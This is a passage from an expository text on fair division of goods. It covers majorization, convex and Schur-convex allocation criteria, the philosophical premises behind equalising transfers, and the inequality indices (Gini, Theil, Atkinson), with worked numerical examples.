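Majorization only compares allocations with the same total. Utilitarian-optimal allocations all have the same total, so this restriction doesn't matter when choosing among them, but it does when maximising an increasing concave function over all allocations. Mosler gives the corresponding test for that case, a weak form of majorization. Every symmetric, increasing and concave function ranks x at least as high as y exactly when, for every k from 1 to n, the k worst-off people in x together have at least as much as the k worst-off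 people in y.

This explains the earlier disagreement over Alice, Bob and Charlie, where the sum of logarithms chose values of 2, 1 and 0.1 and the sum of square roots chose 0, 2 and 2.9. The sums of the one, two and three smallest entries are 0.1, 1.1 and 3.1 for the first vector and 0, 2 and 4.9 for the second. The poorest person does better in the first, but the two poorest together do better in the second, so neither passes the test.

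When k = n, the condition requires x to have at least as large a total as y. So these functions never all rank a more equal allocation above one with a larger total. However small the difference in totals, some function in the class is close enough to the plain sum to rank the allocation with the larger total higher.

### Schur-convex and strongly Pigou–Dalton criteria

A function Φ is Schur-convex if Φ(x) ≤ Φ(y) whenever x is majorized by y. It is strictly Schur-convex if the inequality is strict except when x is a rearrangement of y. Mosler shows that a function is Schur-convex exactly when it is symmetric and no equalising transfer raises its score, and strictly Schur-convex exactly when it is symmetric and every equalising transfer lowers its score. The average distance from the mean is Schur-convex but not strictly so. Transferring one unit from the first agent to the second changes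 (6, 4, 2, 0) to (5, 5, 2, 0) but leaves the average distance unchanged, because both agents are above the mean.

Zhu and colleagues call a criterion strongly Pigou–Dalton if its score falls whenever two agents' values move strictly between their old levels and all other values stay the same. Their definition doesn't require the total to stay fixed, but they compare only utilitarian-optimal allocations, which all have the same total. Since they also require symmetry, their criteria are the strictly Schur-convex ones.

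Every symmetric strictly convex function belongs to this class, but so do other functions, such as the sum of pairwise differences. This sum is 6 for (4, 1, 1), for (3, 3, 0) and for the vector halfway between them, (3.5, 2, 0.5). A strictly convex function that gives the first two vectors equal scores must give the third a lower score. So no strictly convex function ranks vectors in the same order as the sum of pairwise differences.

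Maximum Nash welfare also belongs to the class because it first maximises the number of agents with positive value. The product of the positive values alone would not belong, since an equalising transfer from (4, 2, 0) to (4, 1, 1) lowers it from 8 to 4.

Admitting these extra criteria creates no new disagreements, so requiring a criterion to be additive or convex settles no further comparisons. Mosler lists several classes of functions whose members all agree on exactly the same comparisons: the Schur-convex functions, the symmetric convex functions, and the additive functions that sum a single convex function over the components. The Schur-convex functions all agree when one allocation majorizes the other, and the additive ones already disagree when neither does.

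Many results about convex criteria need only the transfer property. For example, no equalising transfer is available at an optimal allocation. Zhu and colleagues also proved that all strongly Pigou–Dalton criteria select the same allocations when goods are indivisible and worth 0 or 1 to each agent.

The sum of pairwise differences may not have a unique minimiser. If the feasible vectors are those on the line segment from (4, 1, 1) to (3, 3, 0), all of them minimise it, whereas the sum of squares has a single minimum, at (3.5, 2, 0.5).

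Convexity also matters when allocation rules can randomize. Banerjee and colleagues study divisible resources that arrive one at a time, each usable by only some of the agents. Their rule, water-filling, gives each resource to the eligible agents who have the least so far. They measure a rule by its regret, the gap between its score and the best score possible in hindsight. For every Schur-convex criterion, water-filling has the smallest worst-case regret of any deterministic rule. When the resources are fixed in advance and competing rules can randomize, their guarantee covers symmetric convex criteria but not all Schur-convex ones.

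Their counterexample has two agents and a total of 2, and the goal is met only if both agents end up with more than 1/2. Suppose the first unit can go to either agent and the second to only one of them. Water-filling splits the first unit equally, so one agent ends up with exactly 1/2 and the goal is missed. Giving the whole first unit to an agent chosen by coin toss succeeds half the time.

### Least majorized vectors

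A feasible value vector is least majorized if every other feasible vector majorizes it. If such a vector exists, it minimises every symmetric strictly convex criterion, and the only other minimisers are feasible rearrangements of it, so people who disagree about whether to use squares, exponentials or logarithms would still choose the same allocations. Deo-Campo Vuong (2026) uses this in *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources* to define the best outcome in hindsight without specifying a criterion.

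Conversely, if one feasible vector minimises every convex criterion, then every other feasible vector majorizes it. The choice of criterion is therefore irrelevant exactly when a least majorized vector exists.

In the example with six goods, (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) are both least majorized. But if (0, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 10) were the only feasible vectors, neither would be least majorized. No equalising transfer would turn either one into the other, and each would be optimal for some convex criterion.

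Frank and Murota prove that if a least majorized vector exists, leximin and leximax both select one. So if the two criteria select vectors with different numbers in them, no least majorized vector exists. In their example, leximin selects (2, 0, 0, 0) and leximax selects (1, −1, 1, 1). Agreement between the two criteria does not prove that a least majorized vector exists. If only (2, 2, −2, −2) and (3, 0, 0, −3) were feasible, both would select the first, which is not least majorized. A reliable method is to minimise the sum of squares and compare the partial sums of the result with those of every other feasible vector.

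Even when a least majorized vector exists, the criteria can disagree about how to rank other vectors. In the example of Zhu and colleagues, if three agents want all 14 goods, every convex criterion selects a 5–5–4 split. But (0, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 10) are also feasible, and the criteria still rank them in opposite orders. The choice of function would matter again if a further constraint ruled out the even splits.

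## The case for ranking allocations this way, premise by premise

Every comparison so far has assumed that an equalising transfer makes an allocation better. This is one of five premises in the argument for choosing allocations with a convex criterion:

1. Only the value vector matters.
2. One agent's values are comparable with another's.
3. It doesn't matter which agent has which value.
4. An equalising transfer is an improvement.
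5. Avoiding waste comes first, so the choice is only among utilitarian-optimal allocations.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a criterion should rank allocations by their value vectors and ignore the order of the entries. With premise 4, it must also prefer a vector to any other that majorizes it, unless the two are rearrangements of each other. Premise 5 ensures that all the vectors have the same total, as majorization requires. If one vector is majorized by all the others, it ranks highest, tied with any feasible rearrangements of it.

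The five premises don't imply that the criterion must be strictly convex. Symmetry and strict convexity together guarantee premise 4, but the sum of pairwise differences also satisfies it. That sum can give two different vectors and their midpoint the same value, which a strictly convex criterion never does. None of the premises rules out such ties, and excluding them is mainly a mathematical convenience.

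The premises also leave some pairs of vectors unranked, such as (0, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 10). Moulin's *Cardinal Welfarism* treats being able to compare any two vectors as a basic requirement of rational choice. Any formula meets that requirement, so it doesn't determine which of these two vectors is better.

### Only the values count

Premise 1 is a form of welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state of affairs depends entirely on the utilities in it (Sen 1979, *Equality of What?*). It is easiest to accept in small problems. Moulin distinguishes welfarism as a complete theory of social justice from welfarism as a way to divide a few goods, where utility can be something as concrete as the vitamins a person gets from a share of fruit. If two allocations give every agent the same value, no agent has a reason, based on their own share, to prefer one to the other.

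But the value vector doesn't record how an allocation came about. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that most goods already belong to particular people and so aren't available for distribution. If B had built the A/B good in the example with six goods, B would have a claim to it regardless of the sum of squares. Others think people should get what they deserve, which depends on what they have done.

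*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) sets these objections aside by considering only cases where nobody has a special claim or deserves more than anyone else. Some cases are clearly like this, such as furniture left jointly to four brothers. Parfit also believes that most cases are like this at the fundamental level, which Nozick would deny. In practice, people can often handle ownership by taking owned goods out of the pool before dividing the rest. Desert is harder to handle, because someone who did more of the work may deserve a larger share without having a claim to any particular good.

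Procedures can matter as well. Parfit notes that when a good is indivisible, justice may require a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance. In the example with six goods, tossing a coin for the B/C good can produce the same value vector as giving it to whoever is friends with the organiser. A defender of premise 1 therefore has to treat procedural fairness as a separate requirement.

### Comparing one agent's values with another's

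Suppose A reports each wanted good in this example as worth 2 instead of 1. Maximizing the total now requires giving A both the A/B good and the A/C good. A ends up with five goods, one of the others gets the sixth, and the last agent gets nothing. Before the change, every convex criterion ranked this division last. Reporting 1.01 would have the same effect.

Whether values are comparable depends on what they measure. According to Moulin, the distance from someone's home to a public facility is an objective fact, and the amount of a vitamin someone needs is largely objective too. Tastes for cake or art have no common scale.

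One reply is to let agents report only whether they want a good. A bundle's value is then the number of wanted goods in it, so agents cannot exaggerate how much each one is worth. However, a good that one person needs and another would mildly enjoy counts the same for both. The common unit is also essential. Benabbou and colleagues consider agents for whom every useful good adds the same amount, but that amount differs between agents. Maximum Nash welfare and leximin can then select different allocations.

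The other reply is to normalise by giving every agent the same number of points to spread over the goods. With 10 points each, A wants five goods and values each at 2, while B and C want two goods each and value each at 5. The allocation with the largest total then gives A only the three uncontested goods, as in the original winning allocations, and doubling A's reports no longer changes anything. But an agent who wants few goods now has a stronger claim to each of them than an agent who wants many.

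Normalising also discards information that may matter. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. Suppose, for example, that the two divide 100 units of income and that the other person's utility is the square root of their income.

| Aim | Income of disabled person | Income of other person | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of utilities | 20 | 80 | 2.24 and 8.94 |
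| Largest sum after normalising | 50 | 50 | 3.54 and 7.07 |
| Equal utilities | 80 | 20 | 4.47 and 4.47 |

Maximising the sum gives less income to the person who already gets less out of it. Normalising makes the two people look identical, so it corrects the difference in income but hides the fact that one of them gets less out of the same amount. Sen also discusses scaling utilities so that equal gains have equal moral importance by definition, and says this meets little resistance "mainly because it says so little". Maximum Nash welfare doesn't need a common scale, because multiplying one agent's values by a constant doesn't affect which allocation it selects.

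### Treating every agent alike

Moulin describes symmetry as equal treatment of equals, since it allows a criterion to treat agents differently only because of their utilities. But agents can have unequal claims. Suksompong and Teh (2023) point out in *Weighted Fair Division with Matroid-Rank Valuations* that larger schools have a claim to more of a shared pool of resources, and that close relatives often have a claim to more of an inheritance than distant ones.

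Weighted rules give each agent i a weight wᵢ for their entitlement and maximise

w₁f(v₁) + … + wₙf(vₙ),

where vᵢ is agent i's value for their own bundle and f is an increasing concave function. This handles unequal entitlements but makes the choice of f matter more. Suppose that two agents divide six goods, each wants all of them, and the second agent has twice the entitlement of the first. With logarithms, the best split is 2–4, which matches the entitlements. With square roots it is 1–5. If the entitlements were equal, both functions would choose 3–3.

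Adjusting the values for entitlement doesn't restore the agreement either. Suksompong and Teh give an example with two goods, both wanted by two agents with weights 1 and 2. If we multiply each agent's value by their weight, the possible vectors are (2, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 2). The vector (1, 2) has the largest minimum and (0, 4) has the largest total, so no vector is best by every comparison of partial sums. Dividing by the weights instead gives (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0.5), and again no vector is best by every comparison, because (1, 0.5) has the largest minimum and (2, 0) has the largest total.

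Another approach is to treat an agent with weight 2 as two people who each receive half of the agent's bundle. Every strictly concave function then selects 2–4 in the example with six goods, because that split gives each of the three people two goods. This approach makes sense for schools and other groups, whose members are separate people. It is less convincing for an inheritance, since a daughter entitled to twice a nephew's share is still one person.

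### Why an equalising transfer might be an improvement

Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, applied the transfer principle to incomes and argued for equality because it increases total welfare. If everyone gets the same welfare from the same income, and extra income adds less welfare the more a person has, then the poorer person gains more from a transfer than the richer one loses. Dalton compared unequal incomes to unequal rainfall, which is bad for farmers because it reduces the total crop.

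This argument can't support premise 4. The entries of a value vector are already values, and an equalising transfer leaves their total unchanged, so no crop is lost. Premise 4 needs a different reason to care about how a fixed total is distributed.

Parfit distinguishes two such reasons. Egalitarians object to some people being worse off than others. On what Parfit calls the Priority View, benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, regardless of how anyone else is doing. Parfit compares this to breathing at high altitude, which would be just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

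Egalitarians and prioritarians both support premise 4, egalitarians because the transfer narrows a gap and prioritarians because the gain goes to the person for whom it matters more. Some egalitarians object only to giving people unequal shares, so they may not object to inequality that nobody chose. But they can support the premise too, because in fair division somebody chooses the allocation.

With a fixed total, the same criterion can express both views. Minimising the sum of squares minimises variance, a measure of inequality. When six goods worth 1 each are divided, it is also equivalent to maximising the sum of 12z − z². An agent's first good then counts for 11, the second for 9 and the third for 7, so each additional good matters less, as the Priority View requires.

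The two views differ more over agents whose values are the same in both allocations. Moulin argues that these agents shouldn't affect the choice. A continuous ranking that meets this condition compares allocations by applying the same function to each agent's value and adding the results. The condition fits the Priority View, in which each person's level counts separately. Egalitarians have less reason to accept it. Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, describes equality as essentially comparative, and under a criterion that includes pairwise differences, the importance of a gain can depend on what everyone else has.

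Sufficiency views reject premise 4 altogether. If what matters is that everyone has enough, and one good is enough, then (4, 1, 1) is no worse than (3, 2, 1). If the aim is for as many people as possible to have enough, a transfer can make things worse. With a threshold of 3, turning (3, 3, 0) into (3, 2, 1) leaves one person with enough instead of two.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that the Priority View can favour small benefits for people already well off over substantial benefits to others. This objection has less force against premise 4, because an equalising transfer gives one agent exactly as much as it takes from the other. Someone who cares mainly about a threshold could minimise the total shortfall below it plus a tiny multiple of the sum of squares, which would act almost entirely as a tie-breaker. But this reply doesn't help those who want to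 maximise the number of people above the threshold, since they think some equalising transfers make things worse.

The premise may also not match ordinary opinion. In *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, Amiel and Cowell (1996) argue that the standard version of the principle may be inappropriate given how people appear to perceive inequality.

A different problem arises when the values are probabilities. In an earthquake example from Blanchet and colleagues, each protection level is the probability that a building survives. With levels of (1, 1, 0), exactly one building collapses. With (2/3, 2/3, 2/3), the expected number is still one, but all three might collapse together. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, in this model, more equal protection always means more uncertainty about the total loss if nobody knows how the collapses are related. A planner who wants to avoid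 a catastrophe might therefore prefer the unequal allocation. This objection doesn't apply when the values are certain, as they are in most of the examples here.

### Avoiding waste without shutting anyone out

Premise 5 is needed because a criterion that measures only inequality can favor changes that make people worse off. Every pure inequality measure ranks (1, 1) above (1, 5), since both agents have the same amount in (1, 1). But moving from (1, 5) to (1, 1) takes 4 from the second agent and gives the first agent nothing.

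Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006), in *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources*, give an example where minimising inequality harms the worst-off agent too:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Both goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Agent 2 | 5 | 7 | 17 |

Giving good 1 to agent 1 and good 2 to agent 2 yields (3, 7), which has the smallest gap. Swapping the goods yields (12, 5), where the worst-off agent has 5 instead of 3. Premise 5 excludes (3, 7) because its total is 10, and the largest possible total is 17. Two allocations reach that total, (12, 5) and (0, 17), and every convex criterion ranks (12, 5) above (0, 17).

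Philosophers disagree about whether removing inequality in this way is good in any respect. Parfit's Levelling Down Objection is that if inequality is bad in itself, it would be in one way better if the sighted lost their sight and nobody gained, which many people find absurd. Temkin accepts this implication because he thinks it is unfair that some people are blind and others aren't. He thinks a world where everyone is blind is better in that respect, but not better overall, because equality is not all that matters.

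Temkin argues that the objection gets much of its force from the idea that one situation can't be worse than another unless it is worse for someone. This idea is open to doubt, because it can be unjust for vicious people to fare far better than they deserve even if that is bad for nobody. Temkin adds that most prioritarians also depart from the spirit of the idea, since they think the same benefit improves the world more when it goes to someone worse off.

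Parfit (2012) replies that a moral theory can get the overall verdict right and still be wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse. That matters for moral theory, but less for choosing an allocation, where only the overall verdict counts. Neither philosopher would blind the sighted to make people equal, so neither position supports a criterion based on inequality alone.

Premise 5 is much stronger than it needs to be to rule out (1, 1). Sen objects that putting the sum first lets even the smallest gain in it outweigh the most blatant inequality. In the earlier example with a house and a football, premise 5 favors the allocation that leaves agent 1 with nothing, because its total is 42 rather than 39.

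Moulin gives a similar example, in which five people in an office choose one of six music programmes. Three of the programmes please two people each, and the other three please three each. If everyone gets 10 from music they like and 1 from music they don't, a programme with the largest sum pleases three people. If instead one person gets 10 from music they like and the others get between 3 and 6, the programme with the largest sum pleases only that person and one other.

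This conflict disappears when each good is worth 0 or 1, or more generally with matroid rank valuations, because premise 5 then rules out only waste. With more finely graded values, it is better to replace premise 5 with the weaker premise that a gain for one agent at nobody's expense is an improvement. Maximising a sum of strictly increasing, strictly concave functions satisfies this weaker premise and ranks (1, 5) above (1, 1).

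As the example of Alice, Bob and Charlie showed, the choice of function determines how much of the total can be given up to help the worst off, and the Priority View doesn't tell us which function to choose. Parfit says we have to judge how much priority the worse off should have. Egalitarians who also value the total face the same problem. With two agents, for example, they could maximise the total minus c times the gap. They would then prefer (1, 5) to (1, 1) if c is below 1, and (1, 1) to (1, 5) if it is above 1.

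### Showing that a procedure must stop

Researchers also use convex functions for a practical reason that doesn't depend on these moral arguments. Suppose a procedure improves an allocation one exchange at a time. If every exchange lowers some function Φ, the procedure can never return to an earlier allocation. Indivisible goods can be allocated in only finitely many ways, so the procedure must eventually stop. Φ is then called a potential function.

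Benabbou and colleagues use the sum of squares like this for matroid rank valuations. Their procedure starts from a utilitarian-optimal allocation in which no agent holds a good that adds nothing to their value. It then looks for an agent i who would still prefer agent j's bundle after the removal of any one good. If there is one, j gives i a good that raises i's value by 1. They prove that j's value must be at least 2 higher than i's before the exchange, so this is an equalising transfer. It changes the sum of squares by

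(vᵢ + 1)² + (vⱼ − 1)² − vᵢ² − vⱼ² = 2(1 + vᵢ − vⱼ) ≤ −2.

With m goods, the sum of squares starts at no more than m² and can't fall below 0, so there can be at most m²/2 exchanges. For example, if three agents want all of six goods and one agent starts with everything, the procedure can run as follows:

(6, 0, 0) → (5, 1, 0) → (4, 1, 1) → (3, 2, 1) → (2, 2, 2).

The sum of squares falls from 36 to 26, 18, 14 and 12. Benabbou and colleagues chose squares mainly to make the proof easy to explain, and note that any symmetric strictly convex polynomial would also work.

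The procedure can stop without minimising Φ. In the original example with six goods, it makes no exchanges if it starts from (5, 1, 0), which has the highest sum of squares. C has nothing and envies A, but A holds only one good that C wants, so the envy disappears when that good is removed. With divisible goods, a falling score doesn't guarantee that the procedure stops, because it can make an endless series of smaller and smaller transfers that each lower the score.

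The argument also works with a ranking instead of a numerical function. Endriss and colleagues study agents who negotiate exchanges among themselves and accept one only if it raises the smallest value among those involved. Every such exchange improves the allocation according to leximin, so the negotiation must end. They prove that the final allocation makes the smallest value in the whole group as large as possible.

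This result requires allowing exchanges that change the total and involve more than two agents. In another example from the paper, agent 3 values two goods at 10 together but at only 1 each. Agent 1 values the first good at 6 and the second at 1, and agent 2 values the first at 1 and the second at 6. If agent 3 starts with both goods, the vector is (0, 0, 10). Giving agents 1 and 2 the goods they prefer would lead to (6, 6, 0), which has a larger total and leaves only one agent with nothing. But agent 3 can't give a good to just one of them without lowering the total, so a procedure restricted to equalising transfers would make no transfers.

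## Inequality measures as convex criteria

Several standard measures of income inequality rank value vectors in the same order as a strictly convex criterion, as long as the total and the number of agents stay fixed. Choosing the utilitarian-optimal allocation with the lowest variance or Theil index therefore amounts to using such a criterion. The Gini index, the best-known measure, is an exception. It falls with every equalising transfer but isn't strictly convex.

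### Four measures and the sums behind them

Let μ be the average of the n agents' values, so that the total is nμ. The variance is the average squared distance from μ, and expanding the square gives

V = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − μ)² = (1/n) Σ zᵢ² − μ².

With the total fixed, μ² is a constant, so V rises and falls with the sum of squares. Dividing by μ² gives the squared coefficient of variation,

V/μ² = Σ zᵢ²/(nμ²) − 1,

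which is another increasing function of the same sum.

The Theil index compares each agent's value with the average on a logarithmic scale and gives more weight to agents who have more:

T = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ/μ) ln(zᵢ/μ) = Σ zᵢ ln zᵢ/(nμ) − ln μ.

Minimising T is therefore the same as minimising the sum of z ln z. Zhu and colleagues use an entropy criterion, the sum of sᵢ ln sᵢ, where sᵢ is agent i's share of the total. This sum equals T minus ln n, so it ranks allocations the same way as T.

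Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, started from welfare instead of distances. Suppose everyone had the same amount. How much would each person need for welfare to be as high as it is now? Economists call this amount the equally distributed equivalent, and the Atkinson index is the proportion by which it falls short of the average:

A = 1 − (1/μ) [(1/n) Σ zᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) for ε > 0 and ε ≠ 1,

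A = 1 − (z₁ × … × zₙ)^(1/n)/μ for ε = 1.

The number ε measures how strongly the person using the index dislikes inequality. The World Bank handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* uses the parameter 1 − ε for the same family, so a lower value there means more aversion to inequality.

The convex criterion behind the index depends on ε:

- If ε is below 1, z^(1−ε) is strictly concave and A falls as its sum rises, so the criterion is minus that sum.
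- If ε is above 1, z^(1−ε) is strictly convex on positive values. The outer exponent is negative, so A rises with the sum, and the criterion is the sum itself.
- If ε is 1, the criterion is minus the sum of logarithms, because the logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

When ε is 1 or more, every vector containing a zero has an index of 1, so the index can't rank (4, 2, 0) against (5, 1, 0).

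For (4, 1, 1) and ε = 1, the equally distributed equivalent is the cube root of 4, about 1.59. Three equal shares of 1.59 add up to 4.76, so an equal division could reach the same welfare with 79% of the total of 6. The index is the remaining 21%.

| Measure | (4, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 2 | 0.67 |
| Squared coefficient of variation | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Theil | 0.231 | 0.087 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1/2 | 0.111 | 0.045 |
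| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0.206 | 0.091 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0.333 | 0.182 |
| Gini | 1/3 | 2/9 |

### The Gini index

The Gini index is half the average difference between two agents' values, divided by the average value:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |zᵢ − zⱼ|/(2n²μ).

The double sum counts each pair twice, so G = D/(n²μ), where D is the sum of pairwise differences. For (4, 1, 1) this is 6/18, and for (3, 2, 1) it is 4/18. In large populations, G is the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal, as a fraction of the area under the diagonal. Endriss (2013), in *Reduction of Economic Inequality in Combinatorial Domains*, sums heights at n points instead of measuring areas. This gives n/(n + 1) times the usual figure and doesn't affect the ranking.

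Every equalising transfer lowers D, because it shrinks the gap between the giver and the receiver without increasing the sum of the other gaps. If a third agent is above both or below both, one of their distances to that agent grows by exactly as much as the other shrinks. If the third agent starts between them, the sum of the two distances can't grow.

The index isn't strictly convex because D depends on the order of the agents in a very simple way. If z₍₁₎ is the smallest value and z₍ₙ₎ the largest, then

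D = Σₖ (2k − n − 1) z₍ₖ₎.

With three agents, the weights are −2, 0 and 2, so D is twice the gap between the richest and the poorest. D is linear as long as the agents stay in the same order, because the weights don't change. A mixture of two vectors with the same order therefore has a D exactly equal to the average of theirs, as with (3, 2, 1), which is halfway between (4, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2).

The Robin Hood index is the share of the total that would have to move from agents above the average to agents below it to make everyone equal. It is 1/3 for (4, 1, 1) and 1/6 for (3, 2, 1). It lacks even the strict transfer property, because a transfer between two agents who are both above the average leaves it unchanged.

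### Units and sensitivity

Doubling every value quadruples the variance but leaves the other measures in the table unchanged. Economists call measures that don't change in this way scale invariant. Schneckenburger, Dorn and Endriss (2022), in *Minimising inequality in multiagent resource allocation*, compare scale invariance to saying that inequality shouldn't depend on the currency. The property matters when allocations have different totals. For example, (1, 3) has a lower variance than (4, 8), 1 compared with 4, but a higher squared coefficient of variation, 1/4 compared with 1/9.

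When totals are equal, the variance and its scale-invariant version always rank allocations the same way. With some other convex criteria, changing the unit can reverse the ranking even when the total is fixed. For example, the sum of 2⁻ᶻ is 0.50 for (2, 2, 10) and 1.03 for (0, 5, 9). If we count the same goods in hundreds, so that 5 becomes 0.05, the sums are 2.90550 and 2.90546, and the order reverses. Anyone using an exponential criterion therefore has to justify the unit as well as the function.

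The measures also differ in whether they are more sensitive to transfers among the rich or among the poor. Suppose four agents have (11, 9, 3, 1), and one unit can move either from the agent with 11 to the one with 9 or from the agent with 3 to the one with 1. Either transfer closes a gap of 2.

| Criterion | Fall in score, 11 to 9 | Fall in score, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of cubes | 60 | 12 |
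| Sum of squares (variance) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of pairwise differences (Gini) | 2 | 2 |
| Sum of z ln z (Theil) | 0.100 | 0.523 |
| Minus the sum of ln z (Atkinson, ε = 1) | 0.010 | 0.288 |
| Sum of 1/z (Atkinson, ε = 2) | 0.002 | 0.333 |

The two transfers reduce the variance equally. The transfer at the bottom reduces the Theil and Atkinson indices more, while the one at the top reduces the sum of cubes more. For the additive criteria, the effect of a transfer depends on how sharply φ curves at the level where the transfer takes place. The curvature of z² is the same everywhere, that of z ln z is proportional to 1/z, and that of the functions behind the Atkinson index is proportional to 1/z^(1+ε). At five times the level, a small transfer across the same gap therefore counts a fifth as much under the Theil index and a twenty-fifth as much under the Atkinson index with ε = 1.

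The US Census Bureau's *Atkinson Index* describes the measure as more sensitive to the lower end of the distribution as ε approaches 1. Under the formula, this sensitivity keeps growing as ε rises above 1. When Atkinson applied the index to international data, the ranking of countries depended heavily on ε.

The effect of a transfer on the Gini index depends on the agents' ranks, not their income levels. Moving one unit from an agent to the next poorer one lowers D by 2, whether the two are rich or poor, as long as their order doesn't change. Moving one unit from the agent with 11 to the agent with 1 lowers D by 6, because two other agents lie between them. In a large population, a transfer across a given income gap therefore has the most effect where the most agents have incomes within that gap.

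### When all welfare functions agree

Atkinson's 1970 paper also identified the comparisons that don't depend on the choice of function. As Foster and colleagues describe the theorem, it covers distributions of the same total income, and welfare functions that apply the same increasing, strictly concave function to each person's income and add the results. Every such welfare function ranks one distribution at least as high as another exactly when the first's Lorenz curve is nowhere below the second's.

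This follows from the theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya that x is majorized by y exactly when, for every convex φ, the sum of φ over the entries of x is no greater than the sum over the entries of y. The function −φ is concave but may not be increasing. Adding cz for a large enough c makes it increasing over the relevant range. This adds the same amount, c times the total, to the welfare of both distributions, so the comparison doesn't change. Requiring strict concavity doesn't change the test either, because adding a small enough strictly concave term to a concave function can't reverse a strict inequality.

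For economists, the theorem gave the Lorenz curve an ethical meaning. If two curves don't cross, people who disagree about how quickly extra income loses importance still agree on which distribution is better. If the curves cross, these people can rank the distributions differently, so choosing a single index to rank them means adopting one of their views. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar results in 1969. Atkinson learned of Kolm's paper only after his own 1970 article had been accepted, according to a tribute to him by Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017). Le Breton thinks Kolm was probably the first to see how useful such results were for welfare economics.

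Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett (1973), in *Notes on the measurement of inequality*, removed the requirement that welfare be a sum. A symmetric, increasing and quasi-concave function is enough, because a vector with a higher Lorenz curve is a mixture of rearrangements of the other vector, and such a function can't assign the mixture less welfare than the rearrangements. This larger class includes μ(1 − G), the average μ reduced in proportion to the Gini index G, which isn't a sum of separate contributions because each person's weight depends on rank.

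In 1983, Shorrocks extended the comparison to unequal totals by multiplying the Lorenz curve by the average income. The height of this generalised Lorenz curve at one fifth is the total income of the poorest fifth divided by the size of the whole population. In an example from the handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, the average income is 25,000 rupees and the poorest fifth receive 3% of the total, so the height is 750 rupees. For value vectors, comparing generalised curves is the same as comparing the sums of the k smallest entries for every k. This test determines whether all increasing, symmetric and concave functions rank two vectors the same way.

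The difference between the two curves matters if someone can throw goods away. Suppose A discards an uncontested good in the example with six goods, turning (3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 1). The poorest agent's share of the total rises from 1/6 to 1/5 and that of the two poorest from 1/2 to 3/5, so the ordinary Lorenz curve rises. The Gini index falls from 0.22 to 0.13, although nobody has gained. But the sums of the one, two and three smallest entries are 1, 3 and 6 before and 1, 3 and 5 after, so the generalised curve falls, and no increasing, symmetric and concave function takes a higher value after the change.

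However, generalised Lorenz curves often do not settle the choice. In the example with the house and the football, the sums are 0, 20 and 42 for the allocation with the largest total; 9, 19 and 39 for the leximin allocation; and 6, 21 and 41 for the allocation that ties with the leximin allocation for the largest product. Each pair of curves crosses, so the welfare functions disagree about which allocation in each pair is better.

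### Minimising an index over indivisible goods

Most of this theory concerns money, which can be transferred in any amount. Endriss points out that with indivisible goods, the existence of an allocation with values (3, 32, 4) doesn't guarantee that one with values (13, 13, 13) exists. Computer scientists have nonetheless studied what happens when a group tries to minimise an inequality index for such goods.

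Aleksandrov, Ge and Walsh (2019), in *Fair Division Minimizing Inequality*, give an example in which three people each rent one of three cars:

| | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Skoda | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Toyota | 3 | 1 | 8 |

Two allocations have a Gini index of 0. In one, everyone gets a car worth 8 to them, and in the other, everyone gets a car worth 1, so minimising the index does not distinguish between them. Maximising the product of the values avoids this problem, since the product is 512 for the first allocation and 1 for the second. Considering only utilitarian-optimal allocations also avoids it, but leads to the allocation with values of 3, 7 and 18, which has the largest total.

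Minimising the index can also rule out every efficient allocation. In another example from Aleksandrov and colleagues, agent 1 values two goods at 1 and 2, and agent 2 values them at 3 and 1. Minimising the Gini index gives the agents values of (1, 1), although swapping the goods would give them (2, 3). Changing the numbers can make the proportional loss in total value arbitrarily large.

Endriss guards against such losses by starting from an existing allocation and allowing only Lorenz improvements, which raise the generalised Lorenz curve somewhere and lower it nowhere. Endriss also gives an integer programme, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, that is meant to find the improvement with the lowest Gini index. But the programme maximises the sum of the heights of the generalised curve, which is the same as minimising the Gini index only when totals are equal. The heights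 before scaling add up to 10 for (3, 2, 1) and 9 for (2, 2, 1), so the programme would select (3, 2, 1) even though its Gini index is higher. I think the sum of heights is the better objective for choosing an allocation.

Even finding one improvement can be hard. If two agents have the same additive values, looking for an equalising transfer means asking whether a given split of some numbers into two piles can be made more even. Endriss proves that no fast method can always answer this unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. With such a method, one could quickly prove that a set of numbers has no perfectly even split by presenting the most even split and checking that nothing improves on it, and short proofs of this kind aren't thought to exist in general. In related work on the Atkinson index with ε = 1, Schneckenburger and colleagues prove that deciding whether any allocation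 gives everyone the same value is NP-hard, even if all agents have the same additive values, so no fast method is known or expected.

They also ask whether agents could minimise this index through a series of deals, each involving only some of the group. The participants in a deal can't always tell whether it reduces inequality. Suppose a deal raises two agents' values from 3 and 2 to 5 and 5. If a third agent has 6, the index falls from 0.099 to 0.004. If the third agent has 2, it rises from 0.019 to 0.079. This difficulty arises only because the deal changes the total. With a fixed total, the index falls exactly when the product of all the values rises. The participants can check this from their own values, as long as the other agents' values are positive.

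Schneckenburger and colleagues solve the problem by also telling the participants the average value in the whole group. The participants can then accept a deal exactly when it raises the geometric mean by a larger proportion than it raises the average. Every such deal lowers the index, so the process must stop, and it stops only at an allocation with the lowest possible index.

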